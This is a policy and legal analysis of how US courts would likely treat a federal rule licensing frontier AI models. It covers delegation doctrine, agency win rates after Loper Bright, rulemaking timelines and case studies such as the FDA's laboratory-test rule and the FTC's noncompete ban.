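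The commission also relied on a private company to run the fund and estimate the contributions. The Court accepted this because the company was subordinate to the commission, which kept the final decision. That is encouraging for proposals to have licensed auditors or private regulators oversee AI, as long as a public agency can overrule them.

The Supreme Court last struck down a statute for delegating too much power to the executive branch in 1935, and a statute directing an agency to prevent unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm would almost certainly be specific enough today. Gorsuch, who dissented in *Consumers' Research* with Thomas and Alito, has suggested that Congress may leave agencies the details but not the important policy decisions. An AI statute that let an agency decide which models were too dangerous to sell might well fail his test.

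Thomas set out a different theory in his tariff dissent. He would let Congress delegate most of its powers freely, except the power to make rules under which people can lose life, liberty or property. He considers importing a privilege, so Congress could give the President the tariff power. Selling software domestically probably is not a privilege, so Thomas might vote against a licensing statute for American developers even though he voted to uphold the tariffs. Dreeben expects challengers to keep raising nondelegation arguments in the hope of reviving them, but they currently lack the votes.

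### The FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests

A 2025 ruling against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the closest analogy to what might happen if an agency stretched an old statute to cover AI. The case concerned medical tests that a laboratory designs, makes and uses itself rather than selling as kits. Examples include some COVID-19 tests, genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule treating such tests as medical "devices" under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, with requirements to be phased in over four years. The rule added only ten words to an existing definition (Gonzalez 2025, *Ten Words We Won't Miss*).

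The FDA had long maintained that it had this authority but had chosen not to use it. Laboratories disagreed, and Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule* reports that many of the more than 6,500 comments on the proposal disputed the FDA's authority. A trade association sued within weeks of the final rule.

On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for eastern Texas vacated the FDA's rule treating laboratory tests as devices (Papagiannopoulos, *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*). The statute defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article. Jordan read this to mean a physical product, and he regarded a laboratory's test as a professional service. Congress had passed a separate law for laboratories in 1988, which a different agency administers. The ruling was among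 the first on an FDA rule after *Loper Bright*, according to Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025), so the agency could not ask the court to defer to its view of what a device is.

The FDA chose not to appeal, as AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) records, and restored the old wording that September. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's opinion, which no appeals court has reviewed. It is still a bad sign for an agency that relies on an old statute to regulate AI. The FDA lost even though it had claimed the power for decades and the tests did much the same job as kits it already regulated. Commerce has less history to rely on, and it would face the same distinction between a product and a service whenever a company sells access to a model it keeps on its own servers.

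The choice of court mattered too. Faegre Drinker's *Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs) Do Not Qualify as 'Devices'* (2025) explains that Jordan followed recent decisions of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which treat nationwide vacatur as the default remedy. A developer or trade group with a plausible connection to Texas could also challenge an AI rule there.

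### A worked example: approval before release

Suppose the Commerce Department, after notice and comment, forbids anyone to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without its approval. The rule covers both downloadable weights and hosted models, and it applies to sales to Americans as well as foreigners.

If Commerce issued the rule under the Defense Production Act, a developer would argue that the act's general clause only lets the government carry out powers found elsewhere in the act, and that none of those powers includes approving products. Title I covers directing orders and supplies, and section 705 covers collecting information. Commerce would reply that national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure from hacking, and that Congress chose the flexible word "appropriate".

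The developer would very probably win, and a court could rule that way using Kagan's approach to the tariffs, without the major questions doctrine. When Congress wants to require approval, it says so explicitly, as it did for new drugs and nuclear reactors, and the Defense Production Act has no comparable provision for AI models. The more conservative justices could add that no President has used the act this way in 75 years. A declared emergency would not help Commerce much.

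The Export Control Reform Act would be a better choice because Congress wrote it to deal with the security risks of technology. The developer would argue that a power over exports does not cover domestic sales. Commerce could reply that foreigners can reach anything a company offers online, but the rule would cover even a model sold only to verified Americans. A challenger under this act generally cannot use the APA and must show that the agency violated a clear limit in the statute. Licensing purely domestic sales under an export law is one of the few actions that might meet that standard, so the developer would probably win on that part of the rule if the court agreed to hear the case.

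Commerce's lawyers would probably foresee this and require approval only before foreigners get access, which would have almost the same practical effect, as it did in June. The developer would then rely on the tariff decision. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, works through this argument for the semiconductor controls that President Biden imposed under the same act.

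On Gorsuch's reasoning, a challenger would argue that the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce, so the President has no power of his own to impose a sweeping control on civilian products if the act does not clearly authorize one. The Commerce Department's power to restrict exports for "foreign policy" purposes also looks as open-ended as the power to "regulate" imports.

But the government's case is stronger than it was on tariffs. Congress wrote the export law to replace controls that rested on emergency powers, and it included an interagency process and other conditions. Some of the technology has military uses, which brings in the President's authority as commander in chief. Del Terzo concludes that civilian and military uses may overlap. A frontier model is a good example, since the same system can draft a contract and attack a network.

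The limited review would help Commerce even more than these arguments. A challenger can win a major questions case by showing that Congress did not clearly authorize the rule, but in a suit outside the APA it must prove that the agency disobeyed a clear command from Congress. The emergency powers act in the tariff case has no comparable exemption from review. Commerce could therefore probably keep requiring approval to send model weights abroad. Its position on hosted models would be weaker, since a judge who shared Jordan's view might see hosting as a service that transfers no technology. Commerce could still win, because a challenger would have to show more than an arguable mistake.

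Suppose Congress enacts a statute telling Commerce to set testing requirements for frontier models, and the department adds that a model may not go on sale until it passes. Commerce would argue that testing is pointless if a developer can release a model that fails. The developer would reply that requiring information about a product is different from forbidding its sale, just as regulating imports is different from taxing them.

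The developer would probably win this case too, even though the statute is new and its delegation is specific. All six justices who rejected the tariffs noted that Congress uses different words for different kinds of power, and here Congress would have chosen the weaker kind. Commerce's chances would improve if the statute also let it set conditions for release, because a judge might then treat approval as one of those conditions, particularly under Barrett's approach.

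Finally, suppose Congress grants the power explicitly. The act requires Commerce's approval to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, tells the department to refuse if release would create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and lets it define "release" and adjust the threshold. The developer could no longer seriously argue that Commerce lacked authority to require approval. Even Gorsuch, who demands the most clarity, would find the power in the text. A nondelegation claim would attract a few votes at most, if *Consumers' Research* is a guide.

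Disputes would then be about the limits of Commerce's power. Commerce might require new approval whenever a company fine-tunes an approved model, and the company would argue that fine-tuning is not a "release". Judges would decide how much freedom Congress gave Commerce to define that word, then accept any reasonable definition within those limits. Commerce would have a good chance of winning, but it could lose if it counted every software update as a release.

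Commerce's reasoning would be easier to attack. Nobody could challenge the 10^26 threshold as arbitrary, because Congress set it. But if Commerce later lowered it, the department would have to defend the new number against critical comments. It would also have to explain what evidence makes a risk unreasonable, which is difficult when the science of testing is unsettled. A rule that let officials refuse approval whenever they were not satisfied, with no stated criteria, could easily lose in court. A developer could also challenge an individual refusal over the same gaps.

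Free speech would be a separate problem for any approval system, especially one covering weights that anyone can download. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into a licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees little room for federal rules on open-weight models after a series of Supreme Court decisions.

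Apart from that, Commerce would probably win under the full statute, though it might lose the first case if the court found its explanation inadequate. It could then gather better evidence, answer the comments it had neglected and reissue the rule. A department that lost because the Defense Production Act didn't authorize its rule would have to ask Congress for that authority.

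## How often agency rules lose in court

For years the usual estimate was that federal agencies win about 70 percent of their cases. Brookings put the average at 69 percent across eleven studies. Recent counts range from 16 percent to more than 70 percent, mostly because researchers counted different things, so people on either side of the argument over AI rules can cite a figure that supports their position.

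### Major rules since 1996

Studies of agency win rates usually start from court opinions, so they leave out rules that nobody challenged. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, instead starts from all 1,870 "major" rules that agencies issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. The label comes from the Congressional Review Act, not the major questions doctrine, and mostly means that a rule affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. A testing rule for frontier models might well qualify.

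Nobody sued over 78.7 percent of these rules. Challengers took 397 to court, and judges issued at least one opinion on 320 of them. The judges upheld 49 percent of those 320 in full.

Agencies did worse in court over time. Challengers sued over 16.8 percent of the Clinton administration's major rules and 28.0 percent of those from Trump's first term. Courts fully upheld 63 percent of the Clinton rules they reviewed and less than a third of the Trump rules. The George W. Bush and Obama administrations fell between the two, closer to Clinton. For Biden's rules, the Institute for Policy Integrity's *Biden Rules Through 2023* (2024) reports a challenge rate of 20.1 percent and a win rate of 40.7 percent, but cautions that many cases were still pending.

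These percentages count a rule as upheld only if it survives intact in every court that hears a challenge. Counting opinions instead raises the first Trump administration's win rate to about 45 percent, because a rule that won in two courts and lost in a third then counts as two wins and one loss rather than one loss.

Agencies differ even more than administrations do. Challengers sued over 18 percent of major rules from the Department of Health and Human Services but 76 percent of those from the EPA. Courts fully upheld almost three-quarters of the Federal Communications Commission rules they reviewed, but only 36 percent of the EPA's. The EPA's win rate rises to just over 62 percent if mixed results count as wins, including rules that judges sent back to be fixed but left in force.

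Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Winning Record, but Some Attorneys Dispute Its Numbers* (2020) describes a disagreement between the EPA's lawyers and the Institute for Policy Integrity over how to count wins. The EPA reported that it had won two-thirds of 58 significant cases under Trump, while the institute listed nine wins in 47. The agency counted procedural victories, such as a ruling that a court could not review its decision, but the institute did not. When a court upheld most of a toxic chemicals rule but struck down one important section, the EPA recorded a win and the institute a loss. Both sides had an interest in the result. The institute had filed briefs against some Trump policies, and Goodson, who worked on the study of major rules, is its deputy director. But he and his colleagues have published the study's dataset, so anyone who disagrees with their choices can recount the cases.

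Revesz (2025), in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, blames the growing difficulty of defending agency rules in court partly on the Supreme Court and partly on politics. Revesz ran OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, for the last two years of the Biden administration. He writes that state attorneys general began routinely suing over the rules of presidents from the other party. Greg Abbott, now governor of Texas, said of his time as the state's attorney general, "I go into the office, I sue the federal government and I go ..." Republican attorneys general often filed in small court divisions in Texas and neighboring states, where a single judge known to be skeptical of regulation heard every case.

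The figures on where challengers sue fit that account. More than half of the challenges to Clinton's major rules began in the D.C. Circuit, compared with 12 percent of the challenges to Trump's. In the institute's Biden data, 37.8 percent of first filings were in the Fifth Circuit. Agencies also had to defend the same rule in several places at once for 10 percent of the challenged George W. Bush rules and 33 percent of the challenged Trump rules.

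Dimenstein and colleagues found that judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents upheld major rules equally often. Their data cover two administrations from each party, so any preference judges had for their own party's rules may have canceled out. Outcomes do differ by party in the narrower field of labor law. Since March 2021, the National Labor Relations Board has won 70 percent of its appeals before panels with a Republican-appointed majority and 81 percent before panels with a Democratic-appointed one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* (2026).

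### After Loper Bright

Almost all of those major rules reached court while judges still deferred to agencies under *Chevron*. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, examined court decisions from the six months after the Supreme Court ended that deference. Six decisions fully upheld a new agency rule and 31 went against one, so new rules lost in 83.8 percent of them.

In 16 of the 31 decisions against agencies, a judge had only suspended the rule or blocked its enforcement early in the case, usually after finding that the challenger would probably win. Thirteen decisions canceled a rule at least in part, and two sent a rule back for more work. Excluding the early orders, agencies lost 15 of 21 decisions, or 71 percent.

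Craig also counted decisions rather than rules, so one unpopular rule could produce several losses. At least four of the early orders concerned a single Education Department rule on gender identity. Her sample includes only decisions that cited *Loper Bright*, so it overrepresents cases about an agency's legal authority. Agencies had written most of these rules while *Chevron* was still in force, though Craig thinks many would have been vulnerable anyway.

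Agencies did far better when they defended orders about particular companies or people. In the same six months, courts fully upheld 54 orders and rejected 22 at least in part, a success rate of 71 percent. Craig suggests that orders mostly involve the day-to-day administration of a statute, while rules are more likely to take it in a new direction. An AI rule based on an old statute would take that statute in a new direction.

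A longer count, *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), covers 91 lower-court decisions from the first fourteen months after *Loper Bright*. It measures only whether the court agreed with the agency's reading of its statute. Agencies won that point in 52 cases, or 57 percent, which Goodwin and Holm compare with more than 70 percent under *Chevron*. In a few of the 52, the agency still lost the rule on other grounds, such as poor reasoning.

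The government's lawyers see less change. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero 2026) reported a Justice Department attorney as saying that appeals courts had mostly kept upholding agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'* (Shaw) reported that Lindsay Clayton, who helps run the department's tax litigation, told a tax conference the same day that win rates had held steady at around 60 percent and that there had been no "massive unwinding" of regulation. A government litigator has reason to play down the change, but her figure is close to Goodwin and Holm's and to Craig's 62.8 percent for all civil cases, where orders outnumber new rules.

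| Who counted | What they counted | Agency success |
|---|---|---|
| Dimenstein and colleagues | Major rules that courts upheld in full, 1996 to the end of Trump's first term | 49% of 320 |
| Craig | Decisions fully upholding a new rule, June to December 2024 | 16% of 37 |
| Craig | Decisions fully upholding an agency order, same months | 71% of 76 |
| Goodwin and Holm | Decisions accepting the agency's reading of the statute, first 14 months | 57% of 91 |

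Outcomes also vary with the level of court. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits against the second Trump administration. The administration lost nearly twice as often as it won, but its success rate rose on appeal. Part of the reason may be that the government chooses which defeats to appeal, so it would do better on appeal even if appellate judges were no friendlier. Even when an agency has good prospects on appeal, a trial judge can suspend its rule for months.

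Goodwin's group and its critics mostly accept the 57 percent figure but disagree about whether it is bad. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, he calls the *Loper Bright* decision "anti-democratic" because judges can now substitute their own preferences for those of officials who work for an elected president. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, replies that the decision was meant to lower agencies' win rate. It argues that *Chevron* encouraged agencies to go beyond what Congress had authorized, and that the lower win rate means courts have started catching them. The foundation adds that holding agencies to Congress's words is good for democracy because Congress is the most accountable branch.

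Both arguments assume that *Loper Bright* caused the fall, but there is little evidence that it did. The *Chevron* figures come from other researchers using different samples, and the highest, 77.4 percent, covers only cases in which judges applied *Chevron*. Even a random sample of 91 decisions would have a margin of error of about ten points, so the true rate could be in the mid-60s.

*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) offers a better test because it covers a much longer period. Stiglitz trained language models on cases hand-coded by law students, then used the models to find and score disputes over agencies' readings of statutes among about 500,000 published federal decisions since 1875. Courts moved toward deference after 1937 and again with *Chevron* in 1984, but he found no consistent rise in agency win rates after either change. He expects that agencies may lose more often after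 *Loper Bright* but doubts that the change in doctrine will be the reason.

Stiglitz gives two explanations. Judges have too many cases to examine every statute themselves, so they usually go along with the agency whatever the official test is. When they care about a case, any test leaves them enough room to rule against the agency. He expects these to be the most important and controversial cases, which is a bad sign for a major AI rule.

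He also shows why a steady win rate doesn't prove that doctrine is harmless. If courts defer more, agencies may attempt bolder rules, and their win rate can stay the same. Now that courts defer less, agencies should be attempting more cautious rules. A Treasury official at the January conference said that his department now explains its legal authority more clearly at the start of each rule. If agencies also drop their riskiest projects, their win rate could recover while they regulate less. None of these counts would include an AI rule that Commerce abandoned because its lawyers expected to lose.

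### An estimate for an AI rule

Applying these figures to AI requires knowing how likely someone is to sue, as well as how likely the agency is to lose. Industries vary widely in how often they sue. Parrillo (2025), in *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, searched court dockets for suits by industries against their federal health and safety regulators, mostly from 2013 to 2021. Drugmakers, airlines, automakers and nuclear plant operators rarely sued, while power companies, coal mines and trucking firms sued routinely.

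Parrillo found that suits are rare when two conditions hold. First, each company expects to deal with the regulator repeatedly, so the regulator's goodwill is valuable to it. Second, the company's interests fit the regulator's mission, usually because a rule protects the company's own customers. Airlines benefit if passengers trust the safety regulator, but a power company gains little from a rule that protects people downwind.

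Frontier developers clearly meet the condition about repeated dealings. Anthropic negotiated over the June export order instead of suing, and all the leading developers have reasons to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department. It is less clear that they meet the other condition, where they look more like power companies than airlines. A rule about keeping customers' data secure might help sell models, but a rule against catastrophic risk mainly protects people who aren't customers.

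Even if every large developer stayed out of court, others could sue. One of Anthropic's customers challenged the June order. A trade association, a small developer of downloadable models or a group of state attorneys general might challenge an AI rule. A 95 percent chance of a lawsuit seems a reasonable assumption.

Courts ruled at least partly against about 163 of the 1,870 major rules, or 9 percent. Challengers sued over 21 percent of the rules, but 77 of the 397 cases never produced an opinion. When courts did rule, they declined to fully uphold 51 percent of the rules.

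| Rule | Chance of a lawsuit | Chance of losing if sued | Overall chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary major rule since 1996 | 21% | 51% | 11% |
| AI rule, same chance of losing | 95% | 51% | 48% |
| AI rule, Biden-era chance of losing | 95% | 59% | 56% |
| AI rule, EPA's chance of losing, with credit for mixed results | 95% | 38% | 36% |

Most of the difference arises because somebody would certainly challenge an AI rule in court. That alone would make it more than four times as likely to lose as an ordinary rule, given the same judges and the same quality of work by the agency. The range for the AI rule is wide, from about a third to somewhat over a half, and "losing" in the two middle rows includes losing one section of a long rule.

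The method is seriously flawed because it uses the loss rate of rules that challengers chose to fight. Lawsuits are expensive, so challengers tend to pick weak rules. Brookings made this point about Trump's first-term deregulation, where only 19 of at least 143 significant actions had led to the court cases it counted and the administration had won 5 percent of them. If opponents would sue over an AI rule however well the agency had written it, its chance of losing should be lower than the average for rules chosen for their weaknesses. The EPA is a useful comparison because challengers sue over most of its major rules, strong or weak, which is a reason to take the 36 percent seriously.

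Other considerations push the estimate up. The companies affected by an AI rule could afford excellent lawyers, and if Stiglitz is right, judges would look harder at a rule this important. Opponents could also sue in several courts. If three challengers each had an independent 30 percent chance of persuading a different judge to cancel the rule nationwide, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66 percent. In practice judges read each other's opinions, so the chance would be lower, and it would fall further if the Supreme Court ended nationwide vacatur.

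The calculation also leaves out the statute, which probably matters more than anything in the table.

### Which delegations did better

Goodwin and Holm sorted their 91 cases by how the court resolved them. In 18 cases, the judge concluded that Congress had given the agency discretion, and agencies won 16 of them, or 89 percent. In 19, the judge found the statute's meaning plain, and agencies won four. In another 49, the judge had to work out the best reading of unclear text, and agencies won 27, or 55 percent.

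These differences are large, but they partly reflect how judges write opinions. A judge who has decided against an agency has good reason to call the statute clear, and one who wants to uphold a rule can describe the same words as a grant of discretion. The groups are also small, and one of the disputed terms, "crime of child abuse", comes from immigration law and has little in common with business regulation. Still, the pattern fits what the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* about express delegations, so it probably isn't only a result of how judges describe statutes.

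Assuming, only for illustration, that any AI rule has a one in four chance of losing on procedure or reasoning, these figures can be used to compare rules under new and old statutes. A rule under a new statute that expressly grants discretion would survive a lawsuit about 67 percent of the time (0.89 × 0.75), and a rule resting on unclear words in an old statute about 41 percent of the time (0.55 × 0.75). Allowing for the small chance that nobody sues, the risk of losing would be 32 percent under the new statute and 56 percent under the old one. Even a good delegation would leave a considerable risk, because it protects the rule only against challenges to the agency's authority.

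A rule based on the old statute would probably do worse than that, because challengers would also raise the major questions doctrine. That argument succeeds less often than its reputation suggests. Bloomberg Law reviewed 86 decisions from the two years after *West Virginia v. EPA* in which courts directly considered it, and the courts rejected it 64 percent of the time. In 25 of the 55 rejections, the court held that the question was not major, which a court is unlikely to hold about a frontier AI rule.

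The success of this argument depends heavily on the court. Judges in the Fifth Circuit, who produced a third of all the decisions, accepted it in 59 percent of their cases, while judges in the D.C. and Ninth Circuits never did. Courts also split over the Federal Trade Commission's noncompete ban. Craig lists a July 2024 ruling in which a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted the commission's authority to issue the ban, four weeks before the Texas court struck it down.

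None of these studies includes a rule for frontier models, since no court has reviewed one. Most of the rules they cover come from agencies that have run the same programs for decades, and earlier court rulings sometimes protect those agencies. In five of the 91 cases that Goodwin and Holm studied, the agency won because an earlier court had upheld its reading of the statute under *Chevron* and the Supreme Court had left such rulings in place. An agency with a new AI statute would have no earlier rulings to rely on, and its first few cases would set the precedents.

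## How long rules and lawsuits take

Even if an agency wins every lawsuit over an AI rule, models might have changed so much by then that the rule no longer covers the main dangers. Estimates of how long a major rule takes run from about one year to nearly four, and a lawsuit can easily add another year. Agencies have legal ways to go faster, but using them gives opponents another argument in court.

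### From proposal to final rule

Estimates of how long rules take differ largely because a few very slow rules can raise the average far above the median. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* covers 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 and counts from the day each rule first appeared in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of rules in preparation. The median was 401 days. Almost half the rules took less than a year, but 40 took more than five years. Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) uses averages, which for rules of similar economic size were 3.4 years in 2015 and 3.8 years in the first part of 2016. The workplace safety agency's rules took an average of 12 years.

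The Cato Institute and Public Citizen reported compatible figures, although Cato, which favors less regulation, concluded that agencies face too few obstacles, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted agencies to move faster. An AI rule would probably be among the slower ones because it would be new and contested. The EPA's air office, whose rules industry often fights, typically needed two and a half years per rule.

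Other counts start later. Yackee and Yackee measured only the time from the published proposal to the final rule and found a median of about 12 months, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013). The median is only 168 days in a recent sample of 100 rules in FR Tracker's *Regulatory Velocity*, but the sample includes routine aircraft safety directives that the Transportation Department finishes within days.

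An agency can also take years to begin. *Aviation Rulemaking*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 76 significant rules at the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency took at least five years to start work on a quarter of the rules that Congress had ordered. Once work started, the median rule took another two and a half years. Rules under a new AI statute could take similarly long unless the statute sets deadlines.

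Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* suggests that technical difficulty, required procedures and politics cause the delays, but says there is no hard evidence on how much each contributes. Formal White House review accounted for only 3 to 9 percent of the time spent on economically significant rules in the years studied, not counting any time agencies spent preparing for the review. Rules that began with an extra public notice took more than four years on average, but agencies may add that step to rules that are already difficult.

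Agencies finish rules faster when the rules are a political priority. In 2010 Congress passed the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. By the end of 2012, agencies had finished 61 major rules under the two laws. They might move as quickly on an AI statute that the President strongly supports.

However, health and banking regulators already had experienced staff and established ways of measuring what they regulated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a federal AI framework would rely on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not exist yet, and expects building them to take several years. It also warns that if Congress displaced state AI laws at the start, there might be no working rules while they are being built.

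### Rules without a comment period

The APA's "good cause" exception lets agencies skip advance comment when a rule is urgent or comment would serve no purpose. Agencies usually use it to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and is open to comment afterwards. For uncontroversial matters, an agency can publish a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone objects.

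GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, and that 128 of them, about one in nine, had no prior proposal. Those 128 consisted of 116 interim final rules and 12 direct final rules. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the interim rules, most often arguing that waiting would harm the public interest. For 53 of the interim rules, they cited another statute that allowed them to skip the usual procedure, sometimes in addition to good cause. In most years agencies issued between two and ten major rules without a proposal, but they issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, largely because of the pandemic.

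Agencies invited comments on all but one of the interim rules, but they never issued a later final rule for 64 of the 116, so the auditors could not tell whether anyone had considered the comments. An interim rule can therefore become permanent without the agency publicly answering its critics. When agencies did issue a final rule, they almost always discussed the comments.

A direct final rule would not work for licensing frontier models, because a single serious objection would force the agency to withdraw it. Eleven of the 12 direct final rules that GAO reviewed were Energy Department efficiency standards. An interim final rule is more plausible, especially after an AI-assisted attack on hospitals or a power grid.

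An agency that claims good cause to skip public comment takes a considerable legal risk. GAO did not assess whether agencies had used this exception properly, but courts do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes the D.C. Circuit's warning that judges should read the exception narrowly. In 2004, that court accepted good cause for rules that let the government revoke the pilot certificates of foreigners it considered security risks, even though the rules were issued more than a year after the September 11 attacks. In 2012, it struck down an EPA interim rule that had let a truck engine maker pay penalties and keep selling engines that broke pollution limits. In 2022, a federal judge in Florida struck down the mask mandate for public transport, partly because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had not justified skipping public comment.

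An agency that waits too long weakens its claim of urgency. In January 2022 the Supreme Court accepted an emergency vaccination rule for health workers and said the two months spent writing it did not undermine the government's claim of urgency. An AI agency would have more to explain, because officials have publicly discussed the dangers of frontier models since at least 2023. A challenger would ask why the agency had not used that time to collect comments. The agency would have a better answer if it could point to a recent development, such as a new model that could do serious damage earlier models could not.

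If a judge rejects an agency's claim of good cause for skipping public comment, the agency usually has to start again and can lose more time than it saved. Commerce avoids this problem with export controls because ECRA exempts them from the comment requirement. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule a week before President Biden left office, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

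### What a lawsuit adds

A major rule generally cannot take effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it and sends it to Congress. Opponents use that time to ask a judge for a stay. On December 29, 2025, a federal judge in Maine suspended a Health Department drug rebate program three days before it was due to start. Mondaq's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* notes that the order covered every hospital in the program, including those that hadn't sued.

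Litigation delays a rule only if a court suspends or cancels it. Otherwise, companies have to comply while the case continues, so the length of the case matters most when the challenger gets the rule blocked early.

Congress often decides where a challenge begins. Some statutes send challenges straight to an appeals court, while others leave them to a trial court. A case that starts in a trial court can take much longer because the loser can then appeal. Challenges in the D.C. Circuit take 12.7 months on average, about three months longer than the average for all federal appeals courts (Livingston 2026, *The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump's Regulatory Ambition*).

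A lawsuit over a rule may continue even after the agency wins in an appeals court. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Energy Department's efficiency rules for gas furnaces and commercial water heaters in November 2025, about two years after the department issued them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out that decision and told the appeals court to reconsider, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules* (2026).

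The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA*, a dispute over President Trump's order on birthright citizenship, affected these cases less than its reputation suggests. The decision limited nationwide injunctions, but the limit does not apply where a plaintiff cannot get complete relief without one. The justices also didn't decide whether courts may vacate a rule or stay it for everyone under the APA. Lubbers, in *Universal Injunctions Are Severely Limited, But What About Universal Vacatur?*, quotes the footnote that leaves the vacatur question open, which begins "Nothing we say today resolves".

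Trial courts have kept vacating and staying rules nationwide since *Trump v. CASA*, and some have still issued broad injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration before the decision and another 16 in the following year. *CASA* matters most for presidential orders, because the APA does not cover the President. A company challenging an AI regulation could still ask for a stay and then vacatur.

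The law on universal vacatur may change soon. The government has asked the Supreme Court to end the practice in a case about surprise medical bills. WilmerHale thinks the Court may well take the case, because the government has accepted that its rule was unlawful and disputes only the remedy. The justices have already agreed to hear another case, about whether an immigration statute prevents vacatur, and the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) schedules it for argument in December. Since that statute applies only to immigration, the decision may not affect AI rules.

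If the government won its argument that courts cannot vacate a rule for everyone, businesses that an AI rule affects only indirectly would have the most trouble getting relief. WilmerHale gives the example of doctors who object to a formula that insurers must use, since a court cannot easily cancel the formula for those doctors alone. A software company that loses access to a model because of a rule on the model's developer would be in the same position.

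Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Corner Post*, some challengers can sue over a rule many years after an agency adopts it. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, wanted to challenge a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit card fees. The time limit for suing, usually counted from a rule's adoption, had run out before the truck stop opened. The Court let the case go ahead because the rule could not have injured the truck stop before then. In August 2025, 14 years after the rule's adoption, a judge in North Dakota found it unlawful but left it in force during the appeal.

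Under *Corner Post*, the risk of a lawsuit over an AI rule never quite ends, because new companies keep entering the industry. An opponent who missed the original deadline can look for a startup willing to sue and can wait until the courts seem friendly. A new AI statute could prevent this by setting a fixed deadline for lawsuits, but an agency relying on an older law has that protection only if the older law already sets such a deadline.

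### The noncompete ban

The Federal Trade Commission's ban on noncompete agreements went through nearly every stage of this process.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 5, 2023 | The commission proposes the ban |
| April 19, 2023 | The comment period closes, after about 26,000 comments |
| April 23, 2024 | The commission adopts the rule by three votes to two, and Ryan, a Texas tax services company, sues the same day |
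| July 3, 2024 | Judge Ada Brown blocks the rule for Ryan and the groups that joined its suit |
| August 20, 2024 | Brown cancels the rule nationwide, 15 days before it was due to take effect |
| October 18, 2024 | The commission appeals to the Fifth Circuit |
| March 2025 | The commission, under new leadership, asks the court to pause the appeal |
| September 5, 2025 | The commission votes to drop the appeal |

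The commission took more than 15 months to turn its proposal into a final rule, which is close to the typical figures. The trial court took four months to cancel it, and the appeal lasted almost eleven months and ended without a decision on whether the judge was right. The whole process lasted 32 months, and the ban never took effect.

*CASA* would not have saved the rule, because Brown's earlier injunction covered only the plaintiffs and she canceled the rule nationwide through vacatur. A longer comment period would not have helped, since she ruled that the commission had no authority to issue the ban. Opponents had raised that objection from the start, but courts review only final rules, so the commission had to finish all its work before a judge could rule on it. An agency that based an AI licensing rule on an old statute would also risk finishing the rule before learning that it had no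 authority to issue it.

### Congress and the pace of AI

Congress has been slower still. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that called for an independent body to license advanced AI models. More than three years later, Congress has enacted no frontier AI statute, and the pending bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

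Even after Congress passes a statute that delegates rulemaking, the agency must still write the rules, although the FRONTIER Act would set 180-day deadlines. Getting a durable rule therefore means waiting for Congress and then for the agency. An agency could start writing a rule under existing law now, but that rule might fail in court two years later.

Legislators can move quickly when they agree. The House bill to ban TikTok unless its owner sold it was introduced in March 2024 and became law seven weeks later as part of a larger package. Because the law sent challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court was able to uphold it in January 2025, less than nine months after it was signed. California enacted SB 53 exactly a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. The TikTok law and SB 53 both stated their main duties themselves, so neither depended on a long rulemaking.

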